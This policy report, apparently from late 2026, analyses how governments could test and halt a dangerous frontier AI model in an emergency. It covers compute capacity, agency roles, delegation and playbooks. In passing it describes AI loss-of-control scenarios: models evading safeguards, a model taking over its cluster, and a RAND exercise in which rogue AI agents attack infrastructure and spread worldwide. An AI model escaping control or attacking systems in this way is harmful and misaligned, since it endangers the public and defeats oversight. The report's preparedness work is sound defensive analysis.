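Lux has more than 4,000 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. A server has eight chips and 2,304 gigabytes, so it could hold the example model with more than half its memory free. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists 3.5 million server-hours a year, half for the Genesis Mission and half for paying users, including AMD. The research test would use just over 0.1 per cent of the annual total.

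The terms for paying users suit emergencies fairly well. The minimum purchase is 175,000 server-hours over six months, which buyers can spread out or use in bursts. For example, they could run 3,200 chips for 18 days, more than enough for the two-week software search. At $3 per chip-hour, the minimum purchase would cost $4.2 million, although Oak Ridge charges its own rate.

However, Lux's published terms do not let a buyer interrupt other users, so a testing body might have computing hours and still have to wait in a queue. The Energy Department could fix this itself by reserving the right to interrupt other users on the Genesis half. Lux's security controls allow export-controlled data and may be adequate for testing a developer's unreleased model on unclassified research tasks, but they would not be adequate for questions about nuclear weapons.

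Two much larger machines are due at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. The department said construction for Equinox would begin immediately and expected delivery in 2026. But in June 2026 Argonne still described both machines as in the planning stages, and in July the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* put them in the "early stages of development". Officials should not count on either being available for an emergency soon.

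The Genesis Mission's funding is also uncertain. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee recommended a ceiling of about $468 million for related work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the programme. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to the programme. Scientists who already suspect that Genesis is taking their grants may not welcome a rule that also lets officials interrupt their computing.

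Private donors may add to the pool. National Compute, a new company that combines spare capacity from several cloud providers, planned to give the mission $100 million in computing credits, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3 in *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy more computing than Lux can provide in a year. The National Science Foundation has also opened a centre to widen researchers' access to computing (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Both efforts serve science, and neither would help in an emergency unless its terms gave emergency work priority.

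### The classified shortage and the computing roadmap

Classified computing is much scarcer. Mahmood gives the example of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much capacity on classified networks. The chips have 2,240 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run one copy of the example model comfortably. At the speed assumed above, running the model through the research test would take them almost a week and leave no capacity for the test's experiments.

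The weapons laboratories are better equipped. Their classified machine, Venado, was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The research test would use about 30 per cent of it for two days. That is feasible if someone has the authority to interrupt the weapons scientists who normally use it, but no public document gives CAISI that authority.

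Mahmood proposes secure data centres with computing equal to at least 100,000 H100s, built with private companies in perhaps 18 months. That is about 130 times the capacity that the research test needs. The proposal makes more sense as a way to give military and intelligence staff everyday AI services, for which demand is growing. According to the White House, the Defense Department agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks. Emergency testers would need only a small part of such a site, but it would have to be available whenever they had to run tests.

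The White House, in NSPM-11, gave the president's science adviser and the budget director until 3 September 2026 to write a computing roadmap. They do not appear to have published it. They may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum does not require publication and parts of the roadmap are probably classified. But outsiders cannot tell how many chips it calls for, when they would arrive, or whether emergency tests would have priority over daily work.

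The Energy Secretary also has orders under NSPM-11 to use the Genesis Mission for national security work. This might be the quickest way to get emergency rights over existing machines, since the Energy Department already runs both the mission and the laboratories.

### Public machines in Britain and the European Union

Britain has fewer chips than the United States, but its testers are more closely linked to its public machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has more than 1,000 Intel chips. When the British government set up UK AISI in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to this national resource. The government has since pledged to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

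Priority access can mean a place near the front of the queue or a right to stop other jobs, and the public descriptions are unclear about which applies. In an emergency, this difference could determine whether testers start that afternoon or the following week. Isambard-AI is also an open research machine, so testing a dangerous model there would require an isolated section and tighter controls than usual.

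The European Union's largest public supercomputer is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU's joint supercomputing programme can grant special access in emergencies, and the EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. The European Commission could plausibly use such machines to evaluate a model under the AI Act, but the developer would have to provide the weights. The act lets the Commission demand access through an interface, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to hand over the weights.

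The table shows the share of each machine that the 760-chip research test would use. The percentages are rough because they assume all chips are equal, which they are not.

| Machine | Chips | Share needed for the test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, New Mexico | 2,560 | 30% | Running on a classified network |
| Lux, Tennessee | Over 4,000 | Under 19% | Running, unclassified |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 14% | Running, open research |
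| Equinox, Illinois | 10,000 | 8% | Early development in July 2026 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 | 3% | Running, open research |
| Solstice, Illinois | 100,000 | Under 1% | Early development in July 2026 |

Britain, Germany and the United States therefore all have public machines large enough for a serious test. But they mostly lack a published right to clear other work off part of a machine quickly, and a rehearsed way to contain a dangerous model on it.

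### Ageing chips, idle chips and stolen weights

Some officials would object to the government owning chips at all, since private companies are building so much computing that more public money may seem pointless. In its national security technology strategy of August 2026, the White House told agencies to spend where they can best "complement rather than compete with" private investment, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. The strategy also removed data centres from the federal list of critical technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*.

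But the strategy also accepts that government should do more where companies have little incentive to invest. Emergency test capacity is a good example, because few companies would pay to keep chips ready for an investigation that might stop their own work or a customer's.

The objection that hardware ages quickly is sound. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, while one of Lux's has 2,304, and their chips came out only about three years apart. A cluster that runs today's models may not have enough memory for those of 2029. Replacing a quarter of the chips each year would keep some of them current, and testers could use the older ones for the model's experiments. Priority rights avoid most of the problem, because the laboratory that owns the machine has to keep it up to date anyway.

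Keeping chips only for emergencies would also waste most of their capacity. Four research tests a year would use about 2 per cent of an 800-chip cluster's time. The government should let other people use the chips the rest of the time and interrupt them when necessary. Only other cleared users, such as weapons scientists or the NSA's own testers, could share a classified cluster. Regular use would also help staff discover problems such as a faulty cable or an expired software licence before an emergency.

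The risk of theft is harder to reduce. If each site that holds the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in a year, a permanent second copy would raise the total risk to almost 4 per cent. A copy kept for only two weeks would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is a strong reason to bring in weights only when a test requires them and to destroy the copy afterwards while an inspector from the developer watches.

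A government receives a temporary copy only if the developer sends it. To guard against refusal, it could ask for an encrypted copy in advance and leave the key with the developer and an outside custodian, who would release it when a court allowed it or an agreed trigger occurred. Thieves who took the encrypted file would gain little without the key. But the developer would have to deposit a new copy each time it started using a better internal model, and a company that wanted to hide its progress could deposit the old model instead.

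## Who leads and which agency does what

If a developer deposits an old model in place of its newest one, someone in the government has to notice and someone has to decide how to respond. At the end of 2026, at least six offices in Washington could reasonably claim a part in that decision. Neither of the June 2026 presidential documents names the office that would make the final decision in an emergency.

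### Seven jobs in an emergency

A response involves seven jobs, which a government can give to one body or spread among several:

- receiving the warning at any hour, whether it comes from a company, a whistleblower or another agency;
- judging the evidence, including the results of an urgent test;
- deciding which step of the ladder to take;
- issuing the order, under a legal power that the issuer actually holds;
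- dealing with the developer, so that its engineers get one set of requests;
- protecting infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals that a model might attack;
- informing the public and allied governments.

The government should separate the job of interpreting test results from the job of deciding whether to order a halt. An official who has already promised the president a quick halt, or promised a company that there won't be one, will be tempted to interpret the results to fit that promise.

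In the fourteen-day scenario, the prepared government needed 11 days, with three to spare. Suppose the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, each believe they are in charge of judging the evidence. On day 8 the NSA concludes that the model has doubled the pace of the company's research, while CAISI concludes that the pace has increased fivefold. Having two tests is useful, but if the agencies argue for four days about which result to use, the decision comes on day 13 and inspectors confirm the halt on day 15, a day late.

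A job that nobody holds can delay the response just as much. An engineer at the developer might phone CAISSI on a Friday evening, when nobody there is responsible for passing on warnings. If a senior official doesn't hear about the call until Tuesday evening, the response again ends on day 15. Two agencies that want the same job will complain about each other, which makes overlaps easier to find beforehand than gaps like this, where no agency knows the job is its own.

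Consultation can use up the spare time too. If six offices each took half a day to approve a decision, they would need three days working one after another, but half a day if they all received the draft at once.

### The division of labour in June 2026

Executive Order 14409 is mainly about hacking, and it divides the work accordingly. The White House put the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) jointly in charge of the testing framework. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff and the Commerce Secretary. The chief of staff acts through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and Commerce acts through NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISSI. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive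 Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that Commerce was added to the list of those consulted only in the signed version.

The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until Anthropic announced its Mythos model. On the day of the announcement, Horizon reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. Under the order, his department also leads the clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA issues binding directives to protect civilian agencies' computers, and the Attorney General prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI for hacking.

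Under NSPM-11, the Defense Department reviews its rules on autonomous weapons and tries to buy frontier models faster. The NSA's AI Security Center helps willing companies protect their technology. The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence collection and analysis on foreign AI. The Energy Department supports the computing roadmap and applies AI to national security work, and the State Department helps write a strategy for working with allies.

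The table compares the seven jobs with these roles and with CAISSI's existing work.

| Job | Closest holder in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | CAISSI, as the industry's main contact | No public emergency rota and no general federal duty to report |
| Judge the evidence | The NSA for hacking skills, CAISSI for unclassified tests | Neither has a published task of measuring automated research |
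| Decide | The president, with advice from several offices | No named official for urgent cases when he is unavailable |
| Issue the order | Commerce, for export controls | No clear power over internal research |
| Deal with the developer | CAISSI, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House | None of them directs the others |
| Protect infrastructure | CISA, with the Treasury for banks and the FBI for investigating intrusions | CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year by June |
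| Inform the public and allies | Several agencies at home, the State Department abroad | No single spokesperson |

Infrastructure protection is the best-covered job, as one would expect from directives that officials wrote with cyberattacks in mind.

A response led by the Treasury and the NSA would often need the signature of the Commerce Department, which the two agencies only have to consult. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the power behind the June order to Anthropic, yet neither directive gives the bureau a task. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Secretary also holds the president's power under the Defense Production Act to prioritise and allocate most industrial goods and services.

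On 2 December the government had to explain a technical AI risk to the public, and its message was a little confusing. AI companies had told officials about discoveries that weaken some encryption systems. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the NSA called the danger "significant". But the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office that same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

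Both statements can be true, because the NSA's guidance was mainly for the most sensitive government networks. But a hospital's head of security might reasonably have wondered whether to call in staff that night.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. He appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

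Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission who has an engineering degree (Mint, *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). His appointment put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

The White House did not release the charter, but journalists obtained a copy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside government. None of those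 listed comes from the Commerce Department, which has the testing agreements and the export-control power.

The Super Intelligence Force's charter covers threats to biosecurity, water, energy, finance, transport, agriculture and emergency services. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* adds that the group may consider a law requiring developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and ways around their models' safeguards, possibly through automatic alerts. The group will also examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

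This work could fill some of the gaps in the table, particularly in receiving warnings. But alerts about breaches and hacks might not cover the made-up case, in which nobody has broken into anything and the model is doing research very quickly.

The group has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, but press accounts don't give the official start date. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He expects to draw on how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

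The charter reportedly has the group coordinate and make recommendations, but gives it no power to make emergency decisions. According to a passage that Armitage quotes in a Hindi-language article, AI developers are ultimately responsible for the risks their models create. The government's role is to understand the changes and enforce the law. The group could still be useful in an emergency because its members can get the president's attention within hours, but someone else would have to explain to them what the test results mean.

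By December the group was dealing directly with AI companies as well as writing a report. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Developers now have another group of officials who may reasonably expect to hear from them first when something goes wrong.

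The Justice Department has added its own task force, which combines its criminal and civil work on AI and includes the FBI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. A single contact in each department is a sensible arrangement that Commerce and the Treasury could copy.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

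The government's main civilian testing body has had three names in three years. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and gave it the lead on unclassified tests of national security risks. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

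Who directs the center matters more than its name. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce.

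Some of those problems went back at least to June. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over testing and thought the executive order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In November, two former officials revealed in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center reported informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement worried that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

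Both views are plausible, and in an emergency the shorter route might save a day or two. The informality seems the larger problem. If Lutnick told the center to start a test and Cairncross told it to wait, its staff might not know whose instruction to follow. A written rule could settle this, and could also require the center to send its findings to Commerce and the White House at the same time, which would make it harder for either to change them quietly.

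### Four candidates for the lead

Supporters of White House leadership can point to the disputes between departments. Only the president and people acting for him can tell Commerce to sign an order, the NSA to share a finding and the Treasury to drop its objections. But the White House has few technical staff. Horizon reports that the National Cyber Director's office had only a few dozen people in June and had recently lost some of those who worked on AI. Influence in the White House is also informal and shifts quickly. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan led AI policy when the term began, and both had stepped down by November. A company that had quarrelled with the president might also doubt that an order was really based on the evidence.

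An intelligence or defence agency would bring much more technical capability to the lead role. The NSA has secure computers, some of the government's best hackers, and knowledge of what foreign spies are trying to steal. Bessent and Cairncross have pushed to give security more weight in testing, and they largely got what they wanted in the executive order.

OpenAI and others in the industry prefer a civilian evaluator, which could share findings with outside researchers. Analysts thought such sharing would become unlikely under the security agencies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA might also have mixed motives, because if its testers learned that a model could break into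 widely used software, the agency's own hackers might want to keep using the flaw.

In the hypothetical case, expertise may matter more than any of these arguments. The government would need to assess how much a model speeds up research. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but there is no obvious reason a signals-intelligence agency would be better than CAISI at making that assessment.

CAISI's advantages as the lead agency are its agreements with developers and its experience testing their models. However, it has a $10 million budget, no permanent director and no power to give orders. Its acting director also runs NIST, and in a dispute with the NSA would face a general who also leads US Cyber Command. OpenAI's support for the center is weak evidence that CAISI should lead, since most companies would prefer an examiner who can't stop their work. Sacks objects that an overzealous testing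 process could slow innovation, whoever runs it.

A new dedicated unit, which Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024, would avoid several of these problems. Its staff could spend all their time preparing, without an older mission to serve, and could keep a duty officer on shift overnight. But a new unit would need time to recruit and would have to rely on other departments' legal powers. It could also shrink between emergencies. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, after more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, and by the summer of 2025 the office reportedly had no staff.

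Housing a civilian testing team at the NSA may be a partial compromise between civilian and intelligence control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, but it has its own public identity, publishes advice and helps companies that hackers have attacked. The NSA team could likewise publish whatever was safe to release. But the British centre mostly deals with victims who want its help, and its good relations with companies might not last if its job included stopping their work.

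### Lessons from cyber incidents and British emergencies

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to cyber incidents by function. The FBI leads the investigation, Homeland Security helps the victim protect and repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence organises intelligence support. The first agency to learn of an incident has to tell the others quickly. For a significant incident, the agencies form a Unified Coordination Group, in which each keeps its own powers and chain of command.

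The duty to pass on warnings would transfer to AI almost unchanged, and it would have prevented the four-day delay after the engineer's Friday phone call. Dividing the work by function would also transfer well. But the directive treats the company as a victim, while in the made-up case the company is under investigation. The agency helping it secure its weights would need to share what it saw with the inspectors, and the company should know this from the start.

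A coordination group can also lack a clear leader. The government formed one in December 2020, after Russian spies broke into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. Eight weeks later, the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the heads of the agencies handling the response. They called it "disjointed and disorganized" and urged the agencies to name a clear leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already leading it. If senators who received briefings on the response did not know that, some of the people working on it may not have known either. In an AI emergency, officials might not have eight weeks to clear up such confusion.

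Britain assigns each major risk on its list to a lead government department in advance. That department prepares for the emergency and runs the response if it happens. If the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, quickly chooses a department. In serious cases, ministers and officials meet in the emergency committee, COBR, which the lead department usually chairs. For an AI emergency, the obvious candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs UK AISI.

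The lead-department system is weakest when an emergency affects the whole country. The health department led on pandemics but did not control schools, borders or the economy. In 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department system for emergencies of that size and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government kept lead departments but promised the Cabinet Office a larger role.

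An AI emergency could begin as a problem at one developer and become a national one within days, so officials should agree beforehand on what would trigger a change in who leads. In the United States, Commerce could lead while the work was limited to testing and inspection at a single company. A named White House official would take over if the model escaped, if attackers used it against infrastructure, or if two departments disagreed for more than a few hours. CAISI would judge the evidence, with the NSA's help on classified questions, and CISA would protect infrastructure throughout. This arrangement would use existing bodies and could start within weeks, although CAISI would need more staff and a permanent director.

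### When the person in charge can't act

If only one person is named as decision-maker, she may be unreachable, for example on a long flight, or have a conflict of interest, such as shares in the developer. Suppose officials can reach her within an hour 80 per cent of the time, and in any given case she has a 90 per cent chance of being free of conflicts. She can then act in only 72 per cent of cases. With two deputies who each have the same chance of being able to act, independently of the others, at least one of the three can act about 98 per cent of the time. Deputies who travel with her or hold the same shares would add much less.

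Several of the most important officials in Washington already have two jobs. Clayton runs both the intelligence community and the Super Intelligence Force. If attackers used a stolen American model, the NSA's director might have to assess the model and direct military cyber operations in the same week. These officials probably each need a deputy with real authority, even when they are not away.

Conflicts of interest can be institutional as well as financial. If the developer were Anthropic, two members of Clayton's group, Hegseth and Michael, would come from the department that designated the company a supply-chain risk. Financial ethics law would not require them to step aside, because a dispute with a company is not a financial interest in it, but Anthropic's lawyers would raise the dispute in court. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests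 in AI companies. That past job does not disqualify him, but ethics officials should establish now which developers' cases he can work on.

The law limits who can stand in for an official. The president can delegate his statutory powers in writing to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials in their departments. The White House chief of staff does not hold a Senate-confirmed post, so the president could not use that law to let her sign an order under the Defense Production Act. The main law on vacancies lets acting officials replace people who have died, resigned or become unable to work, but it does not clearly cover an official who is still working and has a conflict of interest. A company trying to overturn an order quickly would first check whether the person who signed it had the authority to do so.

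Nuclear regulation offers a good precedent. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to decide as a group. The following year, a reorganisation plan from President Carter gave the commission's emergency powers to its chairman alone. The chairman can delegate them to another commissioner or to staff, and whoever uses them has to report to the full commission afterwards. An AI lead could work under similar rules, although the chairman also has clear legal powers over nuclear plants, and no AI official has such powers over developers.

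The table is a rough guide to how much a substitute could do in an AI emergency. The last row applies only if Congress has created a power to halt internal research.

| Action | Normal decision-maker | Substitute | Limit on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a developer to preserve its logs | Head of CAISSI | Duty officer | Tells the head by the next morning |
| Start an urgent test under an existing agreement | Head of CAISSI | Senior evaluator | Reports within 24 hours |
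| Send inspectors whom the developer has agreed to admit | Commerce Secretary | Deputy secretary | Reports to the White House the same day |
| Halt a training run | President | Cabinet member whom he has named in writing | Order ends after 72 hours unless he confirms it |

The Justice Department has already adopted a small exception of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors may have to notify the department's AI task force before bringing charges, but can skip this step if there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. The same principle would suit CAISSI's duty officer. The officer should be able to ask a developer to preserve logs at any hour without consulting the White House, because doing so costs the developer almost nothing if the warning turns out to be false. A mistaken halt could cost millions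 of dollars a day, so the officer should consult the White House first.

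## Playbooks and exercises

A duty officer authorized to ask a developer to preserve its logs also has to know whom to phone, what to request and what to do if the company refuses. A playbook answers these questions before anyone is under pressure. Exercises test whether the people named in the playbook can do their parts.

### What a usable playbook contains

A playbook for a single rung should take only a few minutes to read. It starts with the trigger, the evidence that puts the plan into effect. It then lists the people to notify, the tasks for the first hour and day, the decision points, and the legal authority for each step. Including draft messages saves time and reduces the risk that two agencies contradict each other. The plan also needs conditions for handing over to another lead and for standing down, or inspectors may stay at a company longer than necessary.

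The sample page below covers on-site verification and is not any government's policy. It assumes the developer is American, rents its cluster and has signed an emergency access agreement.

| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two of these signals within 90 days: an employee or evaluator reports that an internal model has at least doubled the pace of research; the company's figures on AI use conflict with another record; a government test finds that the model matches expert AI researchers |
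| Who activates the plan | The Commerce Secretary, or the deputy secretary if nobody can reach the Secretary within an hour |
| Notification | First hour: cloud provider's duty engineer, then the developer's two named contacts, the lead inspector and Commerce's lawyers. Same day: White House, NSA and CISA |
| First hour | Call from printed numbers. Ask the provider and the developer to stop deleting logs. Start a written record of every call and decision |
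| First day | Check inspectors for conflicts of interest. Get usage records from the provider. Complete the draft warrant application |
| Days 2 and 3 | Bring the team to the site. Test its passes, accounts and software |
| Days 4 to 8 | Compare the developer's logs with the provider's records and the power readings. Interview researchers separately. Check that the model under test is the one in use |
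| Decision points | Hour 48: if the team has no working access, apply for the warrant. Day 6: if the logs leave more than 5 per cent of chip-hours unexplained, inspect the developer's other sites. Day 9: decide whether to recommend a halt |
| Authority | The access agreement. If the company refuses, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if still in force, with a warrant |
| Draft messages | Request to the developer, notice to the provider, note to allied governments, two-sentence press statement |
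| Handover | A named White House official takes over if the model has escaped, if it is attacking infrastructure, or if departments disagree for more than four hours |
| Standing down | The inspectors can explain at least 99 per cent of chip-hours and find no dangerous work. The plan lapses on day 14 unless the Secretary renews it in writing |

For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, 5 per cent is 120,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all day. Setting a real threshold would require inspecting several healthy clusters first, because ordinary record-keeping may be worse than assumed on this page.

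The trigger requires two of the three signals, to limit false alarms. Suppose that in any 90 days each signal has a 70 per cent chance of appearing at a company with a real problem and a 10 per cent chance at a company without one, and that the signals are independent. If one signal were enough, officials would catch 97 per cent of real cases, but they would also wrongly activate the plan in 27 per cent of the 90-day periods when a company had no problem. For six developers, that means six or seven needless inspections a year. Requiring two signals cuts that to fewer than one a year, but officials then miss 22 per cent of real cases.

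A sensible compromise would be to ask for logs and an explanation after one signal, and to inspect only after two. Officials should also have some discretion, because one signal could be strong enough to justify going further. If the head of a company's safety team calls to say that a model has taken over the cluster, officials shouldn't wait for a second signal.

### Plans that existed in late 2026

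CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information voluntarily, in January 2025. A bank that discovered tampering with its AI fraud detector could use the playbook's checklists to decide what to tell CISA, and could find out what CISA would do with the information. The playbook covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It would give no one a reason to call CISA in the made-up case, where nobody has attacked anything.

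In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CISA to revise the standard playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack to account for AI systems and require security chiefs to consult CAISI and others. The changes should help an agency whose own AI tools come under attack, but they would help with loss of control only if the AI system broke into a federal network.

The Super Intelligence Force may produce something broader. MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the group, told CNBC on 12 October 2026 that developers should notify the government of problems with their products. He added that the group was considering how officials could independently verify companies' safety claims. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety* mentions a full risk assessment and federal contingency funding for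 "algorithmic mitigation", but doesn't explain the term. According to the same article, the group is focusing more on standards based on existing law than on assessing what frontier models can do.

A duty to report problems could cover loss of control, since a model that evades its safeguards is clearly a problem. Automated research is harder to cover, because a company whose model has just doubled the speed of its research will probably regard this as a success and might see nothing to report. The rule would have to name the change itself, for example a doubling of research pace within six months. It would also need a deadline and a telephone number, neither of which Kupor is reported to have given.

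Employees also need a number to call. In a loss-of-control scenario from a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, some of the developer's staff are worried but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It would be cheap and could bring in warnings that a company had decided not to send.

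AI companies are doing their own planning, much of it political. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reproduces an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. If government and the companies already rehearse separately, a joint exercise should not be very hard to arrange, and it would at least show whether their contact lists match.

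### Kinds of exercise

American emergency planners divide exercises into those where participants discuss a response and those where they carry it out. The table shows how the main kinds would apply to an AI emergency.

| Kind | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, such as a tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario in one room | Two agencies claim the same job, or nobody has the legal power to act | How long each task really takes |
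| Drill | Carry out one task, such as calling the provider's duty engineer | Wrong numbers, expired passes | Whether the tasks fit together |
| Functional exercise | Work in real time from their usual offices, without sending anyone out | Conflicting reports, overloaded staff, incompatible computer systems | Whether people and equipment work on site |
| Full-scale exercise | Send people and equipment to a real site | Inspectors cannot read the logs, or the test software will not install | How staff perform when nobody has told them to prepare |

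Organisers can run any of these exercises without notice, which is the best way to fill the last gap. In May 2000 the US government ran a large, mostly unannounced exercise called TOPOFF, short for "top officials", which included a simulated plague attack on Denver. Observers described crisis conference calls with 50 to 100 people on the line, which a rehearsal with a set agenda would probably not have produced.

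A good full-scale exercise for on-site verification would have the developer's engineers hide a training run among thousands of ordinary jobs and give inspectors five days to find it. A few people at each organisation would have to know about the exercise beforehand, because a rumour of a government raid could move a cloud company's share price.

Large exercises are too rare to measure reliability. If calls to a cloud provider reach the right engineer only 90 per cent of the time, a single test will still usually succeed. Officials would need 29 successful calls in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was better than 90 per cent. A clerk making one test call a week could complete 29 in about seven months, whereas nobody will hold that many full-scale exercises.

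### What AI exercises have found

CISA based its playbook partly on two tabletop exercises in 2024. The first was in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. The second, in September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, simulated an attack on AI systems in the financial sector. Both exercises covered cyber incidents, and the playbook has the same scope.

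In a far larger series, RAND researchers had completed 52 runs of nine AI crisis scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, according to Girven. The standard version lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people take part, often playing the president's senior national security advisers. Halfway through, they learn that events have taken a worse or stranger turn.

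The scenario closest to loss of control is "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players first hear that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

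The players' choices depended above all on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might mean mobilising forces around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They also wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but were unsure whether the team should belong to the government or be a partnership with developers.

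Players in all four runs wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems but doubted that the government could. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and computer networks, leaving officials without a trustworthy way to coordinate. An AI playbook should therefore be available in print, and the main participants need a way to contact each other that doesn't rely on those networks.

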